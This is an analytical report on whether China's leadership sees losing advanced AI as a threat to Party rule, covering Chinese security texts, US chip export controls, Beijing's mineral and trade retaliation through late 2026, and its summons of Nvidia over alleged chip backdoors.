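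The white paper describes the Party, the people and the country as an inseparable whole, but this statement is too broad to close the gap. A study guide from the Chinese Academy of Sciences uses the same idea to explain how the people's security can be central while political security is the fundamental guarantee. Taken literally, the idea would make any injury to China an injury to the Party. A flood or a foreign tariff on shoes would then be an attack on Party rule, and the white paper's distinction between political and non-political risks would be meaningless.

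### How an ordinary risk becomes political

The white paper twice tells officials to "prevent nonpolitical risks" from growing into political ones. The fuller passage calls on them to plan security in every field with political security in mind, find the channels through which risks pass from one field to another, and block them early. The Chinese version also tells officials to "avoid cross-infection", a medical phrase that the translators left out.

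The instruction makes sense only if some risks start out as non-political. If losing access to advanced chips were already a political threat, there would be no need to prevent it from becoming one. On the most natural reading, losing AI starts as a technological or economic problem and becomes a matter of regime security only if its effects spread.

On 24 November 2022 a fire in an apartment block in Urumqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed barriers put up under the zero-Covid policy. Within three days, protesters in Shanghai were calling on Xi and the Party to step down, and by 7 December the government had abandoned most of its Covid controls. A public health policy had become a political danger in less than a week because millions of people shared the grievance and knew which government was responsible for it.

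The instruction also encourages officials to act before they know whether a risk will spread. An official who wrongly treats a chip embargo as a political danger will probably suffer little for it, while one who overlooks a real political danger may lose their career. Officials therefore have a reason to err on the side of alarm, and the paper's wording doesn't restrain them much. Von Sydow (2025) observes in *Sources of instability* that the drafters describe foreign threats specifically but domestic ones more ambiguously, with an underlying concern that the foundations of stability are under strain. Officials who can't tell exactly what the leadership fears have more reason to report everything.

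### Four ways that losing AI could threaten Party rule

Losing advanced AI could become a political danger by slowing the economy, weakening the military, surveillance and censorship, or damaging the Party's prestige. In each case, losing AI has to cause the harm, and the harm has to threaten Party rule.

| Route | Would losing AI cause the harm? | Would the harm threaten Party rule? |
| --- | --- | --- |
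| Slower growth and lost jobs | Only slightly now, probably more by 2030 | Party texts support this well, though recent experience is mixed |
| Military weakness | Slowly, over years | Probably, if China lost a war |
| Weaker surveillance and censorship | Partly, since older tools would still work | Yes, more directly than on any other route |
| Damaged prestige | Uncertain, and the effect could be the reverse | Plausible, with little evidence |

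#### Growth and jobs

Party documents strongly support the link between growth and political survival. In Chinese, the white paper calls a failure to develop "the greatest insecurity", which the English version softens to "stagnation leads to insecurity". It also says that development problems can turn into security risks.

The weak point is that the AI industry is small. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, a speech to the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, Xi (2026) put China's core "smart economy" industries at 1 trillion yuan or more. A trillion yuan is roughly 0.7 per cent of China's 2025 gross domestic product of about 140 trillion, and the true share is smaller if the figure is for revenue, which includes the cost of bought-in goods. Losing the entire industry overnight would directly erase about two months of growth at 4.5 per cent a year. Xi's figure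 is a minimum, but doubling it would raise the loss to only about four months of growth.

Damage to other industries could be larger, especially once companies throughout the economy rely on AI, as the current five-year plan intends. Even so, the Party has survived bigger shocks. Property and the industries that supply it once made up about a quarter of the economy by common estimates, and the sector has been in a slump since 2021. The slump has caused local protests over unfinished flats, but no visible challenge to Party rule.

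An AI embargo could even reduce unemployment. The white paper calls for the state to manage the relationship between technology and employment, because new technology can put people out of work. Without advanced AI, China would have fewer engineers working on it, but perhaps more clerks and drivers in their old jobs. In the short run, unemployment is therefore a poor reason to expect an embargo to weaken the Party's hold on power.

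#### Military weakness

The 2015 law requires the armed forces to curb armed subversion as well as foreign aggression, so their strength directly affects political security. But suppressing unrest doesn't require advanced AI, since the PLA had none when it cleared Tiananmen Square in 1989.

A lost war, particularly over Taiwan, would be much more dangerous to the Party because the Party bases so much of its claim to rule on having ended China's humiliation by foreigners. Zhu argues in *AI Empowerment of National Security* (2025) that AI can widen the gap in power between states, and that leading countries use their advantage to strengthen deterrence while countries that depend on foreign technology become more vulnerable. Zhu, who directs a think tank at the National University of Defense Technology, a military university, writes that computing power is now the foundation of national power.

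That is a strong claim about China's position among other states, but Zhu doesn't extend it to the Party's position at home. The danger would also take years to develop, because the PLA would lose little capability in the first months. For this to cause a political crisis, China would have to fall behind, fight anyway and lose. Chinese leaders might worry about that long before it happened and conclude that they should act over Taiwan while they still could.

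#### Surveillance and censorship

Surveillance links AI to Party rule directly, apart from AI's economic and military uses. The state uses software to find dissidents, remove posts and predict unrest, and the white paper counts control of public opinion as part of political security. Zhu describes a security system that combines social media data, satellite images and other intelligence to shift from late responses to real-time warnings. Police forces, like the PLA, have sought tools built on DeepSeek.

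But an effort to cripple China's AI aims at *advanced* AI, and much of the Party's apparatus predates it. By 2017, police in Xinjiang were using a system that combined data from cameras, checkpoints and phones, and Beijing imposed its security law on Hong Kong in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Facial recognition runs on small models and modest chips, and censors relied for decades on large staffs and lists of forbidden words. Zhu's examples of AI in security work are mostly American, including Palantir's Gotham and projects at the Pentagon's research agency, which suggests that Zhu is describing an ambition for China more than a system it already depends on.

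An attack that destroyed data centres would do more damage than a chip embargo, because even old systems need data centres to run. The Party would also lose a source of information that it controls if domestic chatbots disappeared or became much worse. Chinese rules from 2023 forbid chatbots to produce content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. Without good domestic chatbots, more people might find ways to use foreign ones, which don't follow those rules, though how many would do so is guesswork.

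#### Prestige

The Party presents technological success as proof that its system works. The white paper cites China's rise in the Global Innovation Index from 34th in 2012 to 11th in 2024 and lists achievements from quantum computers to a lunar probe. Xi has also linked his own authority to self-reliance. If Chinese AI visibly collapsed, people might ask what the money and sacrifice had been for.

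If an embargo or a bombing did serious harm, the Chinese public might just as easily blame the foreigners responsible as the Party. American restrictions nearly destroyed Huawei's smartphone business, but they also made the company a patriotic symbol, and state media celebrated when it released a phone with an advanced Chinese-made chip in August 2023. The protesters of 2022 had only their own government to blame for the lockdowns, whereas an embargo, and even more so a bombing, would be the work of foreigners whose hostility Party propaganda has prepared people to expect.

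The drafters also cite surveys in which more than 90 per cent of Chinese respondents say they trust the government. People in an authoritarian state may hesitate to tell a stranger otherwise, so the surveys don't show how much a failure would hurt the government's prestige. A failure could raise or lower that prestige, and the effect might change over time. People might be angry at foreigners in the first months, then doubt the leadership if recovery took years.

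#### Several routes at once

None of these routes looks likely to bring the Party down by itself, but the combined risk is larger. If, for illustration, each of the four had an independent one-in-ten chance of causing a political crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent.

In reality the crises would be linked. A weak economy would make a military defeat harder to explain, and both would give the censors more to do. These links would somewhat lower the chance of at least one crisis but raise the chance of several together. Such a pile-up seems to be the white paper's greatest concern. It tells officials to prevent risks at home and abroad from feeding each other, crossing between domains and accumulating. An embargo that might remain an economic problem in a calm year might spread beyond the economy during a banking crisis or a struggle over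 the succession to Xi.

### AI as a danger to the Party

Chinese leaders also worry about what AI could do to them. In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission. According to the official summary, the commission called for efforts to safeguard political security and to improve the security governance of data and AI. The summary lists the two tasks side by side without explaining how they are related, but the second is about controlling AI, not acquiring it. The white paper's passage on AI as a security domain also deals with regulation, testing and protection against the technology's risks.

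In the Shanghai speech of July 2026, Xi went further and called for measures to prevent loss of control over AI, which he said should always remain under human control. Arcesati's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* identifies this as Xi's first known reference to loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Xi spoke of AI as a risk to humanity in general and did not mention Party rule or political security, so the speech offers little support for reading the remark as a statement about the Party's survival.

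The Chinese word for "controllable" can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology, according to Arcesati. An essay in the Party's main theory journal the day before the speech favoured a broad idea of human control, including the preservation of human judgement and power. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same forum, offers a simpler explanation for the new emphasis, which is that Chinese leaders could treat the safety of large models as a distant problem while their own models lagged, but cannot do so now that those models are close to the frontier.

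AI could still be important to the Party despite these fears. Xi has spent years purging generals because a disloyal army could endanger Party rule, yet the Party still needs an army. But the fears do show that the leadership doesn't simply believe that more AI makes the Party safer, because then it would not want to limit the technology.

Observers expect such limits to tighten. In July 2026, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* considered what Beijing would do when a Chinese company built a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Four staff members put the chance that the state would keep the model to itself at 10, 15, 20 and 45 per cent. Most thought a staged release more likely, with ministries and trusted companies getting access first. These were informed guesses about a model that did not yet exist, but all four assumed that the government would accept slower adoption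 in exchange for control.

### The crackdown of 2020–2022

Beijing has already shown that it will damage its own technology companies for political reasons. Investors lost more than a trillion dollars in a crackdown that began in November 2020, when regulators stopped what would have been the world's largest share sale up to then, by Jack Ma's payments company Ant Group, two days before trading was due to begin. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba, the e-commerce company Ma also founded, 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market power. That July, days after the ride-hailing company Didi listed in New York, the internet regulator ordered app stores to remove its app, and a year later it fined the company about 8 billion yuan. The government also banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and limited children to three hours of online games a week.

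Officials had several concerns behind the campaign, including financial risk, monopoly and data security. But the campaign also made clear that no entrepreneur could become powerful enough to defy the Party. The leadership would hardly have treated its largest technology companies this way if it had thought its survival depended on their success.

The crackdown is good evidence of how the Party views the companies, but weaker evidence of how it views AI. Most of the targets sold payments, shopping, taxi rides, lessons and games, and the campaign predates ChatGPT. The state was spending heavily on chips at the same time, so the leadership seems to have distinguished between internet businesses it was willing to weaken and technology it needed. In February 2025 Xi held a public meeting with leading private entrepreneurs, including Ma and the founder of DeepSeek. Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk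 argues that Xi learned from the crackdown that the state was unlikely to produce frontier technology without private companies.

Damage that a government chooses also differs from damage that an enemy inflicts. A state may close one of its own ports for a year and still regard a foreign blockade of that port as an act of war. The Party stopped the crackdown when it became too expensive, but it couldn't stop a foreign embargo in the same way, and giving in might look weaker than enduring it.

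### Party discipline and the limits of "security"

When the Central Committee discussed the Party's long-term survival at its meeting of 26–29 October 2026, it talked about corruption and discipline. It adopted a resolution on the Party's governance of itself. The communiqué, published in full as Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), includes an explicit theory of how regimes last. The Central Committee wrote that the Party had found two answers to the "historical cycle of rise and fall" that destroyed earlier rulers: the people's oversight of government and the Party's self-reform.

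In 1945, a visitor asked Mao how the Communists would avoid the decay that had ruined one dynasty after another. Mao gave one answer and Xi later added a second, but neither involves technology. The Central Committee also claimed to have removed "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military", which places the threat inside the Party's own ranks.

A single plenum can't show conclusively what the leadership's priorities are, because each usually has one main subject. A year earlier, the Central Committee devoted its meeting to the five-year plan and demanded extraordinary measures to master chips and software. But the 2026 meeting was about what keeps the Party in power, so the answers it chose are stronger evidence than the subject of an ordinary economic meeting.

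Beijing also objects to what it calls overstretching the concept of national security. The white paper denies that its approach does this or that China seeks absolute security. Xi repeated the objection in Shanghai and applied it to AI. On the face of it, a government that holds this view shouldn't treat a commercial technology as a matter of regime survival.

The denial is hard to take at face value. Goto (2025), in *China Issues a White Paper Concerning National Security*, notes that China itself interprets national security broadly, and a list of twenty domains supports this reading. The formula is mainly a complaint about Washington, which justifies its chip controls on national security grounds. Beijing therefore has a diplomatic reason not to say publicly that AI is vital to Party rule, since doing so would support the American argument that AI is too important to treat as ordinary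 trade.

### Regime security, or a support for it?

That diplomatic motive makes the white paper's omission less informative, since the State Council wrote it partly for foreigners. The 2022 study outline is a better test because its drafters were teaching Chinese officials and had no need to avoid helping Washington's case. Yet its section on technology doesn't mention political security either. Zhu, writing for a Chinese academic audience, also goes no further than national power. If the Party had adopted the doctrine that its rule depends on AI, that doctrine would probably have appeared in one of these texts.

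In the Party's public texts, AI fairly clearly serves regime security, as the army and the censors do, and it ranks below political security in every version of the official scheme. The texts do not go so far as to equate AI with regime security, but the claim that it could become so under stress fits the white paper well, because the drafters expect risks to spread and want officials to intervene before they do. Secret documents could say something different, and the public texts are too few to rule that out.

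How much stress it would take for the Party to see a threat to its rule depends on what it fears losing next. A chip shortage that slowed a few companies would give officials little reason to think about the regime's survival. Losing most of the country's computing power in a week would disrupt police databases, payments and military planning all at once, and officials would have to decide what the loss meant before they knew how far the damage would spread.

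## How has Beijing answered American efforts to slow its AI industry?

Washington has restricted China's access to AI chips since October 2022, so there are now four years of Beijing's actions to compare with the Party's texts. Beijing has responded by complaining, limiting mineral exports and bargaining.

| American or allied measure | Beijing's wording | Beijing's response | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
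| October 2022: US bars sales of the best AI chips and the tools to make them | Washington is protecting its "sci-tech hegemony" | Complaint to the World Trade Organization; limits on the US chipmaker Micron in May 2023 | Controls stayed, and Washington tightened them in October 2023 |
| Mid-2023: Japan and the Netherlands also restrict chipmaking machines | New mineral controls target no country | Licences for gallium and germanium exports from August | Exports resumed under licence; the foreign limits stayed |
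| December 2024: US restricts high-bandwidth memory | Washington is abusing export controls | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US, one day later | Beijing suspended the ban in November 2025 |
| 2025: US tariffs, then a wider blacklist | China will fight to the end, but the door is open | Licences for rare earths in April, much broader controls in October | Truce on 30 October |
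| July 2026: US officials consider sanctions over copied models | "AI hegemony" | Warning of "all necessary measures" | Agreement in September to hold talks on AI |
| 16 November 2026: US rule on chips and remote computing | "Typical economic coercion"; a vow to defend "sovereignty, security and development interests" | Threat of countermeasures if Washington persists | No countermeasures announced by early December |

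### Minerals for chips

Beijing's first response was mostly verbal. The Commerce Ministry challenged the October 2022 American export controls at the World Trade Organization that December, but the complaint has produced no ruling. In May 2023, China's internet regulator told operators of key infrastructure to stop buying from the memory-chip maker Micron. Officials attributed the order to a cybersecurity review, though it looked a lot like retaliation.

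On 3 July 2023, days after the Dutch government had followed Japan in restricting exports of chipmaking machines, China's Commerce Ministry announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need licences. Both metals are used in specialised chips, and China produced about 98 per cent of the world's raw gallium. The ministry denied that it was targeting anyone, but Wei Jianguo, a former vice-minister of commerce, called the licences only a beginning. Washington still tightened its chip controls three months later.

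By December 2024 Beijing could respond within a day. On 2 December Washington restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory to China and blacklisted 140 more organisations. On 3 December China's Commerce Ministry banned exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States.

The 2025 dispute began over tariffs but soon extended to chips. After Trump announced sweeping tariffs in April, Beijing required licences to export seven rare earths, metals used in the magnets in cars, drones and missiles. In May a shortage of magnets closed a Ford factory in Chicago for a week. Washington then stopped American companies from selling China chip-design software, which China's AI industry needed. In a fairly direct exchange, Washington lifted the ban in July after Beijing agreed to approve rare-earth exports again.

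A second round followed in the autumn. On 29 September Washington extended its blacklist to subsidiaries at least half owned by companies already on it. Ten days later China's Commerce Ministry claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. It said it would review exports for making advanced chips, or for AI research with potential military uses, case by case. These rules closely copied the American chip controls, including their reach into third countries. Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. On 30 October he and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to suspend their newest measures for a year.

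The original chip controls were not part of that bargain. But in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, and the next month the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security changed its licensing rules in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales, so China's rare-earth controls cannot alone explain the decision. Still, officials in Beijing had good reason to conclude that mineral controls worked better than protests.

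### Copied models and drones

In July 2026 American officials were reportedly considering sanctions on Chinese AI companies for copying American models by distillation. The Commerce Ministry called this a typical case of "AI hegemony", according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry argued that many American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and pointed out that nearly 200 American start-ups had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. It promised to respond to any action that "substantially" undermined China's interests, a qualifier that left Beijing free to ignore a token sanction.

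Nine days later Beijing did retaliate, but over something else. As China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports, the Commerce Ministry was answering a series of restrictions from the US Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecoms. The responses matched the American measures closely:

- The commission had restricted Chinese drones, and Beijing tightened controls on exports of drones and their parts to the United States.
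- The commission had restricted Chinese testing laboratories, and Beijing suspended follow-up factory inspections by American certification agencies.
- The commission had restricted Chinese routers, and Beijing opened a security review of imported printers and copiers.

The ministry also banned six American organisations from doing business in China because they had helped to enforce sanctions over Xinjiang. Its spokesperson called the package "overall restrained" and said that Beijing wanted to preserve stable trade relations. The word "restrained" implied that Beijing could do more, and the spokesperson explicitly threatened further countermeasures if Washington added new restrictions.

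### The rule of 16 November 2026

Until November 2026, Chinese companies that couldn't buy Nvidia's best chips could legally rent them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had decided in 2009 that selling computing power over a network was not an export (Wiley Rein, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*). Chinese companies therefore rented chips by the hour in countries such as Thailand and Malaysia (Stanciuc, 2026, *China warns US of countermeasures over new AI chip remote access curbs*). Rented capacity abroad had become one of the main parts of China's computing supply.

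The new rule is the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The bureau calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, the Trump administration's preferred term. It wrote that the restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. The rule has four main parts:

1. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, which includes China. The bureau will judge applications case by case.
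2. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if certain reporting conditions are met.
3. Chip factories and packaging companies have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip made for a Chinese designer is not a restricted AI chip.
4. The bureau formally withdraws the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that nobody ever enforced.

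Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days to obtain a licence. The requirement does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, so the bureau was aiming at advanced models and leaving much of China's internet business alone.

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, puts the threshold for a significant volume at 12 million units of "total processing performance", at one data centre or across several linked ones. A chip's score is its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and score about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold.

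At 40 per cent of their peak speed, 760 such chips would perform about 9.5 × 10²⁴ operations in a year and would need more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, the computing limit in China's own draft controls on AI exports. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips to run and adapt models, but not enough in one place to train a very large model in a useful time.

The rule would hurt China's AI industry but fall well short of crippling it. It doesn't affect Chinese-made chips already in China, and it leaves room for licences. The third part could matter more over time, because it gives Washington more power over Chinese designers who have their chips made abroad, a route that Beijing is trying to keep open with its own draft export controls.

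Two Chinese ministries responded to U.S. chip export restrictions on 17 November. At a press briefing, the Foreign Ministry's Guo Jiakun called the restrictions "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries. Guo promised "necessary" measures to protect China's "legitimate rights and interests", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026).

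The Commerce Ministry was more forceful. A spokesperson said that if Washington insisted on going its own way, China would take countermeasures to safeguard its "national sovereignty, security and development interests", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The spokesperson also complained that the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, and asked Washington to return to consultation. Because the threat was conditional and the rule was about to take effect, Beijing could choose when to decide that Washington had "insisted".

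### Shenzhen, three days later

The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. It was their third meeting of the year. Their talks in Beijing in May and in Washington in September had produced a trade board, a plan to cut tariffs and an extension of the trade truce to 10 January 2027 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). In September they also agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The White House said then that a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

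Xi's public behaviour gave no sign that he thought the new rule had endangered his government. He met Trump at the airport, which Ng says he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. In Xinhua's Chinese report of the meeting, Xi warned Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid a major upset in relations. Xinhua recorded no warning about chips and didn't mention export controls. Xi asked only that the two sides communicate more on trade and address each other's concerns.

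Three days after the rule appeared, Beijing chose to tell its own public about a warning on Taiwan but not about one on chips. Xi may have complained about the rule in private, but that choice is fairly good evidence that Beijing ranked Taiwan above chips that week.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, though Xinhua's Chinese report does not use that phrase. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

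The American account goes further. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These are different commitments. A swarm of drones that chose its own targets within rules set by a commander would probably break the first, but it might satisfy the second if a human had launched the operation. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

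Xi and President Biden reached an earlier, narrower and clearer understanding in Lima in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both times, the two governments discussed military AI while Washington was restricting the chips it runs on, so Beijing evidently did not see the restrictions as a reason to stop discussing the technology's most dangerous uses.

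### What Beijing did next

On 24 November, eight days after the rule appeared, the Commerce Ministry made a concession by extending the suspension of its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the United States beyond 27 November, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026). Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Commerce Ministry academy, described this as continued "goodwill and flexibility" in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026). A separate ban on exports to American military users stayed in force.

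Beijing kept the concession short, though. The first suspension had lasted a year, and the new one lasts two months. Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) connected its length to the trade truce. The next three months look like this:

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-December 2026 | Trump and Xi due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami |
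| 10 January 2027 | Trade truce expires |
| 19 January | Public comments on the American rule close |
| 27 January | Suspension of China's minerals ban expires |
| 17 February | Existing data centres must have their licences |

Beijing can therefore wait to see what Trump offers in Miami and whether the truce survives. If it is dissatisfied, it can let the minerals ban return without issuing a new order. That would happen three weeks before data centres have to stop serving Chinese customers or obtain a licence. The timing may be a coincidence, but the arrangement lets Beijing maintain the threat while giving up almost nothing.

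Beijing might also have held back because the rule did less harm than its ministries implied. Bessent said China had ordered few H200s while it built up its own chip supply. Beijing has less reason to fight for companies' right to rent American hardware when it is steering them away from that hardware.

### Xi's strongest warnings

Ministries handle most of these disputes, but Xi has spoken about them himself. On 6 March 2023, five months after the first chip controls, he told business delegates at the annual meeting of China's political advisory body that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. He said this had created severe challenges for the country's development. Chinese leaders usually avoid naming the United States in such complaints, but Xi was explaining China's economic difficulties to worried entrepreneurs,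 and he made no threats.

Xi gave Beijing's sharpest warning in a telephone call with Biden on 2 April 2024. According to China's Foreign Ministry, he said that if Washington was determined to contain China's high-tech development and deprive it of its legitimate right to develop, China was "not going to sit back and watch". In the same sentence, he said China's door would stay open if Washington preferred cooperation.

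Chinese officials have warned before that China would not sit back (*zuoshi buguan*), and military action has followed. In October 1950, Zhou Enlai used almost the same words to warn that China would act if American troops crossed into North Korea. The troops crossed, and China intervened. On 1 August 2022, before Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) would not sit back. Days later, the PLA fired ballistic missiles into the waters around the island.

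In 2022 the spokesperson named the army, but in 2024 Xi said only "we" and did not specify an institution or action. When Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory eight months later, the Commerce Ministry responded.

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Xi gave Biden the four red lines that the white paper later repeated, including China's right to development, and said they "must not be challenged". Washington had been restricting AI chips for two years by then, but Xi didn't say whether this had already crossed the line on development or whether only something worse would. Washington imposed the memory restrictions 16 days later, and Beijing announced the minerals ban the next day.

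In all three statements Xi spoke of harm to China's development. He never said that chip controls threatened Party rule, though he could easily have connected the two in the Lima list, which also covers the political system.

### How strong are these phrases?

The phrases below run roughly from mild to strong in wording, though the speaker's rank matters too.

| Phrase | Who used it, and when | What followed |
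| --- | --- | --- |
| "Legitimate rights and interests" | Foreign Ministry on the chip rule, November 2026 | No announced countermeasure by early December |
| "National security and interests" | Commerce Ministry on telecoms restrictions, August 2026 | Drone controls and other measures the same day |
| "Sovereignty, security and development interests" | Commerce Ministry on tariffs in April 2025, and on the chip rule in November 2026 | Tariffs and mineral controls in 2025; no announced countermeasure by early December 2026 |
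| "Not going to sit back and watch" | Xi, April 2024 | Minerals ban eight months later |
| Red lines that "must not be challenged" | Xi, November 2024 | The same ban, 17 days later |
| "Don't say we didn't warn you" | *People's Daily* commentary, May 2019 | No limits on rare-earth exports until 2025 |

The difference between the first and third phrases has a basis in Chinese law. Article 1 of the 2021 Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law lists the state's sovereignty, security and development interests separately from the lawful rights and interests of Chinese citizens and organisations. Guo's reference to legitimate rights could have been a complaint on behalf of companies that had lost a supplier. The Commerce Ministry presented the same rule as an injury to the state. The ministry had used milder words in July, so this was an escalation.

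It was a small step, though, because in April 2025 the ministry had used the same formula to justify its response to tariffs, which no one considers an attack on the Chinese state's survival. In disputes over Taiwan, officials usually speak of sovereignty and "territorial integrity", and often add that Washington will bear all the consequences. Neither ministry used such language about the chip rule.

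The last row of the table shows the risk of reading too much into wording. *People's Daily* had printed the same Chinese phrase in the editorial that preceded the attack on Vietnam. In May 2019, two weeks after Washington restricted sales to Huawei, the paper used it in a signed commentary, not an editorial, that threatened to withhold rare earths and told Americans not to underestimate China's ability to defend its "development rights and interests". Beijing then took no action on rare-earth exports for almost six years.

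In the technology dispute, the strength of Beijing's wording has often not matched the strength of its actions. Beijing retaliated on the day its spokesperson boasted of restraint, and made a concession a week after vowing to defend its sovereignty. Which institution speaks seems to be a better guide to what it will do. So far the commerce and foreign ministries have handled the dispute, with Xi stepping in at summits. A statement about AI chips from the Defence Ministry or the Central Military Commission would mean more than harsher wording from the Commerce Ministry.

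### Would Beijing answer a crippling effort in the same way?

The simplest reading of the record is that Beijing treats chip controls as a high-stakes trade dispute. It has responded with restrictions of its own, usually ones it could suspend later, and has suspended them when Washington offered something in return. It has never answered a chip control with military force or a military threat.

Xi said in March 2023 that Washington wanted to contain China, yet he kept bargaining with two American presidents afterwards. This suggests that hostile intent alone is not enough to make Beijing treat a technology measure as an attack on the regime. The amount of damage the measure does probably matters more.

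American restrictions have done limited damage so far, because Chinese firms could fall back on stockpiles, export-compliant Nvidia chips, rented computing power and Huawei, so Beijing's mild response is unsurprising. There is little evidence of what Beijing would do if firms lost all of these options at once.

Washington also chose these measures partly because it expected Beijing to tolerate them. Officials who feared a military response would have picked something weaker. The six cases therefore come from the controls least likely to provoke one, and even a random sample of six would be too small to rule out a rare outcome.

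Such a record can be a very poor guide to how a country will respond to harsher restrictions, as Japan showed before the Pacific War. In 1940 the United States restricted exports of aviation fuel and then scrap metal to Japan, which responded with protests, stockpiling and negotiation. In the summer of 1941 Washington froze Japanese assets and in effect cut off oil exports to Japan, which got about 80 per cent of its oil from America. Japan's leaders calculated that their navy would run out of fuel within about two years, and they attacked the United States in December.

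The comparison with Japan is imperfect because chips, unlike oil, are not used up. The PLA could fight for years with the chips and models it has, so Chinese leaders would be under less pressure to act before their forces weakened. They also have a means of retaliation that Japan lacked. If Washington imposed a total embargo on chips, memory and chipmaking tools, Beijing could stop all exports of rare earths and magnets, which would disable factories in America and Europe within months. It has come close to doing this once, and it worked. Even for a very severe embargo, the record is therefore a reasonable guide to Beijing's first move, which would probably be economic and much harsher than anything it did in 2025.

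Beijing's record of trade retaliation is a poor guide to what it would do if that first response failed. Trade retaliation is useful as long as the other side can undo what it has done. Washington can quickly withdraw a licensing rule, but it could not restore a chip factory it had destroyed, so Beijing would gain little by offering minerals in exchange.

The Meng Wanzhou case suggests how quickly Beijing can turn to retaliation outside trade. On 1 December 2018 Canadian police arrested Meng, Huawei's chief financial officer and the daughter of its founder, at Washington's request. Nine days later Chinese authorities detained two Canadians, Michael Kovrig and Michael Spavor, and accused them of endangering national security. Beijing denied any connection, but it released both men in September 2021, within hours of Meng's release. By then American export controls were doing Huawei far more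 damage than the arrest had, yet Beijing had answered them mainly with words. It may have taken hostages over the arrest of one executive because it saw the arrest as a more personal humiliation than any tariff, or because Canada was a safer target than the United States.

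## How has Beijing reacted to suspected sabotage and to American AI that can hack?

Washington announces its export controls, so Beijing knows who has done what and can bargain over it. Sabotage is harder to detect and harder still to prove. China does not seem to have publicly accused a foreign state of wrecking an AI data centre or ruining the training of a model. The closest cases are a suspicion about a chip, an alleged break-in at the institute that keeps China's official time, and complaints about spying on AI companies and their users.

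### The summons of Nvidia

Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful AI chip, to sell in China under American export rules. Washington blocked its sale in April 2025 and lifted the block in July. About two weeks later, on 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's "backdoor safety risks", CTV News reported. The regulator worried that someone abroad could track the chips or turn them off.

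The regulator offered two pieces of evidence, both from the United States. In the English version published by TRT World, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were "mature". A Senate bill of May 2025 would indeed have required exported chips to verify their location, but this suggests that the chips lacked the feature, since lawmakers had little reason to demand one that already existed. The regulator didn't name the experts. It also didn't claim that anyone had found or used a tracking or remote-shutdown function in an H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips contained any backdoor.

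The regulator said it was acting to protect "the network and data security of Chinese users" and cited China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. It treated the matter as a supplier's duty to its buyers, although a foreign government that could turn off thousands of AI chips at once would threaten much more than customers' data.

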